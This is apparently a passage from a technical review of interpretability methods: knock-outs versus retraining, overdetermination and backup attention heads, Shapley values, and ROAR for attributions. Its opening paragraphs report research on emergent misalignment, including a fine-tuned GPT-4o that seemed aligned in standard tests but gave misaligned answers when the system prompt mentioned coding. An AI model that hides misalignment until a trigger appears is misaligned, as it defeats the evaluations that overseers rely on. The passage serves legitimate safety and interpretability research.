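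A model can also remain misaligned despite a low rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the usual test, but substantial misalignment reappeared on two of the eight questions when the system prompt mentioned coding. The study used good examples instead of removing a direction, but testing with coding-related system prompts would also be useful for models trained with a projection or steering.

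### Small models and a known behaviour

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the results of removing directions during training may not carry over to larger models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, so the behaviour itself isn't confined to small models.

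Even in one model, misaligned behaviour depends on how researchers fine-tune it. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time when they trained a small set of added weights, but 0.3 percent of the time when they trained all the weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that details such as the length of the training answers strongly affected how easily good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model.

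Researchers also knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to train a misaligned model before choosing their features. Nadaf found the directions before the harmful fine-tuning by contrasting reckless and careful speakers, but earlier work on emergent misalignment informed that choice of contrast. These methods may be less useful against a side effect nobody has anticipated.

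Finally, a model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning starts. Nadaf found similar reckless-speaker directions for four unrelated topics in the original Qwen model, with an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning prevents the model from using something it already has. Similarly, the rats that lost their motor cortex before learning the lever task had developed with one. A model pretrained without such directions might represent reckless speakers differently, and harmful fine-tuning could then use that representation instead.

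## What each experiment can show about necessity

A network can need a component in two senses. The finished network may fail without it, which a knock-out tests, or a new network may be unable to learn the task without it, which retraining can give evidence about. Researchers have found every combination of large and small drops in performance across the two experiments, but only two combinations are well supported.

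### Four combinations of costs

| Knock-out cost | Retraining cost | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Long-range blocks in a genome labeller, per-position normalization | Good, though the networks were small |
| High | Low | The same blocks, pooled normalization | Good, though the networks were small |
| High | Low | Half the layers of an 8-billion-parameter language model | Fair: the intact model trained on less text |
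| High | Low | Massive activations in language models | Fair: the two experiments used different models, and the new models had a built-in substitute |
| Low | High | Motor cortex in rats | Weak: not an artificial network, and brief silencing did great harm |
| Low | Low | Class-selective units in image classifiers | Weak: knock-outs averaged over classes, and training reduced a property without removing any units |

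Tian's blocks provide the best evidence because the two networks differ only in how their normalization layers compute averages. When knocking out a component and training without it both greatly reduce performance, the trained network relies on the component, and training without it produced no good substitute. When knocking it out greatly reduces performance but networks trained without it do well, the trained network relies on the component or on something removed with it. The drop after the knock-out then doesn't show how much the component adds to the design. Borobia and colleagues accept this limit on their own knock-outs and treat them as a guide to which layers are risky to remove.

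If knocking out the component and training without it each reduce performance little or not at all, the design can do without the component. The trained network may still use it, since other parts of the network can compensate when it is knocked out.

A low knock-out cost also shows that a good network without the component exists, because the damaged network is one. If g* is the best possible network of the reduced design, then

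L(g*) ≤ L(f) + K,

provided that the reduced design can supply the constant that replaced the component's output. If K is low and R is high, training failed to find a solution that was there. The component therefore helps the network learn, as the motor cortex seems to do in rats.

No artificial network fits this combination cleanly. The directions behind emergent misalignment come closest, since removing them during fine-tuning had a much larger effect than removing them afterwards. But removing them during fine-tuning may have stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all.

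How much knocking out a part or training without it hurts performance also depends on the task. Şahin and colleagues' model with weakened induction predicted text much worse overall than the normal model, but its loss was lower on tokens that copying could not supply. The measured effect of the same training run can therefore change from a large increase in loss to a decrease, depending on which tokens are tested.

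### Four claims about a component

The statement that a component is necessary can mean any of these:

- This network uses the component on this input.
- This network can't do the task without it.
- No network of this design can learn the task without it.
- Networks learn the task more slowly or less well without it.

Knocking out a component on a single input can support the claim that the network uses it on that input. If the output changes when the component's value is replaced with a realistic one, the component probably affected the original output. If the output stays the same, redundancy or self-repair may have hidden the component's contribution.

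To show that the network can't do the task without the component, a researcher needs to knock it out on many inputs and with several replacement values. Even then, the result holds only for the current weights. Recovery training tests whether the network could learn to do the task without the component.

Knock-outs can't show that a network had to develop a component, a point Leavitt and Morcos made about selective units. But a single successful retraining run can show that a network of a given design can learn the task without the component, provided the component is really absent.

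Failed training runs cannot prove that a component is necessary. If five runs without the component each had a 45 percent chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in twenty. It would take 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5 percent or higher with the same confidence. Even then, the result would cover only one set of training settings, and a different learning rate or a longer run might succeed.

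Proving that a network can't do a task requires an argument that covers all possible weights. Tian's artificial task allows such an argument, because no predictor limited to nine positions can get more than about 55 percent right. A network with no other source of information can't beat that limit, however long it trains.

Testing whether a network learns more slowly or less well without a part requires comparing the average losses of networks trained with and without it, over several seeds and at several points in training. If the gap closes with time, learning was slower, but a gap that persists suggests a worse final result.

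### Overdetermination

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces one weakness of knock-outs to the theory of causation behind them. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still break if only one of them threw, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

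Two units can overdetermine an output in the same way. Suppose units A and B are both on, and the correct output is 1. If OR joins them, the output is 1 when at least one is on, and if AND joins them, it is 1 only when both are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third kind of connection, in which the units' contributions add up, so each unit contributes ½ in this example.

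| Connection | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Gain from restoring A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Knocking out one unit at a time makes both OR units look useless and each AND unit look responsible for the whole output. Restoration, which starts with both units off and turns one back on, reveals the OR units but misses the AND units. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, which distinguishes all three connections without testing every combination of components.

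The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies it to neurons. If V(S) is the network's performance with only the set S of units working, the value of unit A in a group of n units is

(1/n) × sum over all sets S without A of [V(S with A) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where |S| is the number of units in S and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With two units, this is the average of what A adds when it comes first and what it adds when B is already there. For OR, A adds 1 and then 0. For AND, it adds 0 and then 1. Both averages are ½, so the Shapley value can't tell a researcher whether losing A would do no damage or destroy the output.

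A pairwise interaction, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses, keeps that information:

interaction = cost of removing both − cost of removing A − cost of removing B.

The interaction is +1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for the sum, but its value depends on what the researcher measures. In the earlier two-unit network with weights (1/2, 1/2), the units' contributions to the output add up, so their interaction in the output is 0. Their interaction in the squared loss is 1 − ¼ − ¼ = ½, because removing both units causes twice the error of removing one, and doubling the error quadruples the loss.

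None of these numbers determines how much worse a network would perform if it were trained without A. If A and B carry the same information, a new network can do the task with B alone, however the first network combined them. If each carries information the other lacks, the new network may not be able to do the task without A.

### Does overdetermination occur in language models?

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no clear case of overdetermination in a large language model, where two components act together and either alone would produce the same effect. Known backup heads fit a related pattern, preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Mueller expected the effects of most redundant components to add up, so that removing one would still have a measurable effect.

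*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that process images and text, looking for attention heads that promote an answer from background knowledge when the image conflicts with it. It found 21 in Qwen-VL 7B. In 85.5 percent of the examples where removing all 21 changed the answer, the answer stayed the same no matter which single head was removed. But single removals did reduce the answer's lead, by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads' effects add up, and counting only changed answers makes the heads look like OR units, where any one is enough to produce the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

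*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a case closer to true overdetermination. It tested all 64 combinations of a six-neuron group involved in predictions with "an" and a vowel. It measured the effect with KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the intact model's and grows as they move apart. Removing any one neuron left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing several complementary ones could disrupt the prediction substantially. In another group, which copies from the context, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Other MLP neurons in the same layers were already disabled in the six-neuron test, so the intact model may have even more backups.

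Mueller also warns against assuming that dependence carries over from step to step. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a head may strongly affect a later component without affecting the output, and measuring only the output after a knock-out would miss that effect.

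### Searching for joint effects

Testing every combination is feasible for six neurons, but GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads have 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the component that increases the effect most. With a pure OR pair, however, the first step gives no reason to choose either component, because knocking out either one alone has no effect.

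Backup components are easier to find once a researcher knows part of the mechanism and can remove it first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found the backup heads in GPT-2 Small this way. It also proves that measurements of the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component, so finding such a backup requires a step like this.

Removing the three name movers together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. To test whether any comparable damage would expose the same backups, the study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and effect. When these sets were removed instead, a backup head ranked above another head only 40 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the real name movers.

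Finding no backup is weaker evidence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found in each of four models and ran the same search again. The second search found almost nothing, which counts against a compact backup. But the paper notes that a backup might be spread over many more connections, or appear only with different data or a different measure.

Anyone who tests positions one at a time would dismiss an effect that is spread thinly across many of them. Each of Tian's normalization layers averages over groups of 32,768 values, so changing one distant value has about 0.00003 times the effect of changing the value at the position itself. But the effects of all the values add up to exactly the size of the direct effect, with the opposite sign.

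### Parts that must be removable in any combination

Some recent methods use joint knock-outs to divide up a network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices and trains a second network to predict which of these pieces matter on each input. A piece counts as unimportant only to the extent that it can be removed without changing the output, so the method weakens all the unimportant pieces at once, by random amounts, and penalises any change in the output.

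*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) explains why removing all the unimportant pieces together isn't a sufficient test. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would pass as unimportant, although removing either one alone changes it. The paper's method requires that any combination of unimportant pieces can be removed without changing the output. This also prevents the method from creating a separate piece for each input, because such pieces would interfere with one another whenever several were present.

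Random combinations may miss the most damaging ones, so Bushnaq and colleagues also use gradient ascent to search for the removals that make the output as wrong as possible. They applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters, in which an average of 205 of about 10,000 active pieces mattered for each token. Removing the worst combination of unimportant pieces found in 20 steps of search gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, which rose to 40.2 with 320 steps. Some combinations of unimportant pieces therefore cannot be removed without greatly changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness to such removals is desirable, since a search can exploit faint interference that would rarely matter in practice.

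A method can also meet the requirement without identifying every cause. With an OR pair, it can mark A as important and B as unimportant, because removing B makes no difference as long as A stays.

### Removing input features and retraining

Researchers have had the same dispute over inputs. Attribution methods score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer, and the simplest way to check the scores is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the network was not trained on images with blanked pixels, so it may fail for that reason alone. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), blanks the highest-scoring pixels in both the training and the test images, then trains new networks from scratch, five for each setting.

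The two experiments gave very different results even when the pixels to remove were chosen at random. A network trained on ImageNet classified 76.68 percent of intact images correctly. When a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy without retraining was 0.5 percent, a drop of 76 points. Retrained networks reached 63.53 percent, a drop of 13 points. When tested with ROAR, which retrains networks after removing pixels, many popular attribution methods were no better than random selection at finding important pixels.

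The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different network. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR gives more information about which features matter in the dataset than about the original model, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) adds that ROAR doesn't directly assess the explanation of any particular answer.

An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates the problem. They fitted a linear model to data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly hurt the fitted model's performance but did no harm after retraining, which they take as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features shared a noise signal, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to cancel it. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the remaining four, so ROAR correctly shows that the label can be predicted without the other 12. It would be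 wrong, though, to conclude that the fitted model didn't depend on them.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that if removing pixels lowers accuracy more than removing random ones does, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the case where accuracy doesn't drop. The original network may then have ignored the pixels, or it may have used them while other pixels carried the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses this redundancy by removing a few words at a time and retraining before choosing the next ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests, despite the computation it requires, because it controls for unfamiliar inputs.

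Retraining can also add information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the concern that a new network may learn to recognise the class from the pattern of blanked pixels. Filling the gaps with noisy blends of nearby pixels instead makes the pattern harder for the network to detect.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another information leak. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts as evidence for a different class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels remain, and they often show part of the object. The retrained network learns to use them, which makes a good attribution method look bad.

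To fix this, Cai and colleagues keep the top-scoring pixels instead of removing them, and retrain only the last layer. The earlier layers still process the image as they did in the original network, which partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different model. Their method is also about 100 times faster than full retraining, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes. In three small tests with 90 percent of pixels removed, all three attribution methods did worse than random under ROAR. When Cai and colleagues kept the top pixels, integrated gradients, the method with the strongest theoretical basis, consistently did best.

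Cai and colleagues had expected that ranking, so its agreement with theory only modestly supports the new test. The test can produce results that contradict theory, though, since integrated gradients did little better than random on a larger transformer. Keeping pixels, unlike removing them, shows whether the chosen pixels are enough. If two pixels carry the same information, keeping either one is enough.

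### A protocol for one attention head

Suppose a researcher studies a language model with 144 attention heads and finds one that seems to help it continue lists of names. The following steps use invented numbers and distinguish the possible meanings of "necessary".

1. Knock out the head with several replacement values, both on lists of names and on ordinary text. Suppose the loss on lists rises by 0.60 with zero, 0.25 with the head's output on another input, 0.22 with its average and 0.20 with the best constant. At most about 0.20 then comes from lost information, and most of the damage from zeroing comes from the zero. If only zero did damage, later layers would need a steady input from the head but not its information. If no replacement did any, the head could be idle or have a backup.

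2. Knock out 20 random heads from nearby layers, one at a time and in the same way. If each raises the loss by less than 0.03, the head is unusually important. If several reach 0.20, the damage isn't specific to it. The researcher should report every result, not just the average, and check that nothing else left with the head, such as a path through normalization.

3. With the head removed, knock out each of the others and look for any that now matter more. Suppose one costs 0.05 alone and the pair costs 0.90. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.05, or 0.65, which suggests a backup if it also appears in the logits and exceeds that of random pairs with similar single costs. An interaction near zero suggests separate contributions, and a negative one suggests that the heads work together. If no head stands out, many heads may still share the backup role.

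4. Hold the head's output at the best constant and train the rest of the network, giving an intact copy the same number of extra steps. If the gap between them falls from 0.20 to 0.01 within 1 percent of the original training time, the other components can easily learn the job. If it stays at 0.20, the job is hard to relearn from these weights, though a new network might still learn it.

5. Train at least five new networks with the head's function and five without it, using the same data and seeds. Deleting one head from the architecture won't do, because heads have no fixed jobs before training and another head could take on this one. The researcher has to suppress the function itself, with a penalty or by removing the incentive, and then test whether any head still performs it. Further networks with an unrelated penalty of similar strength would show how much damage any penalty does.

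Suppose the loss on lists is 0.05 higher without the function and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group of five networks. The standard error of the difference is about 0.013, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the unrelated penalty doesn't raise the loss, networks learn the task less well without this function, at least with these settings. If the gap closes in longer runs, they only learn it more slowly. If there is no gap, the networks either don't need the function or perform it in a form that the test missed. If all five networks trained without the function fail completely, a sixth might still succeed, so the next step is to vary the learning rate, the length of training and the method of suppression.
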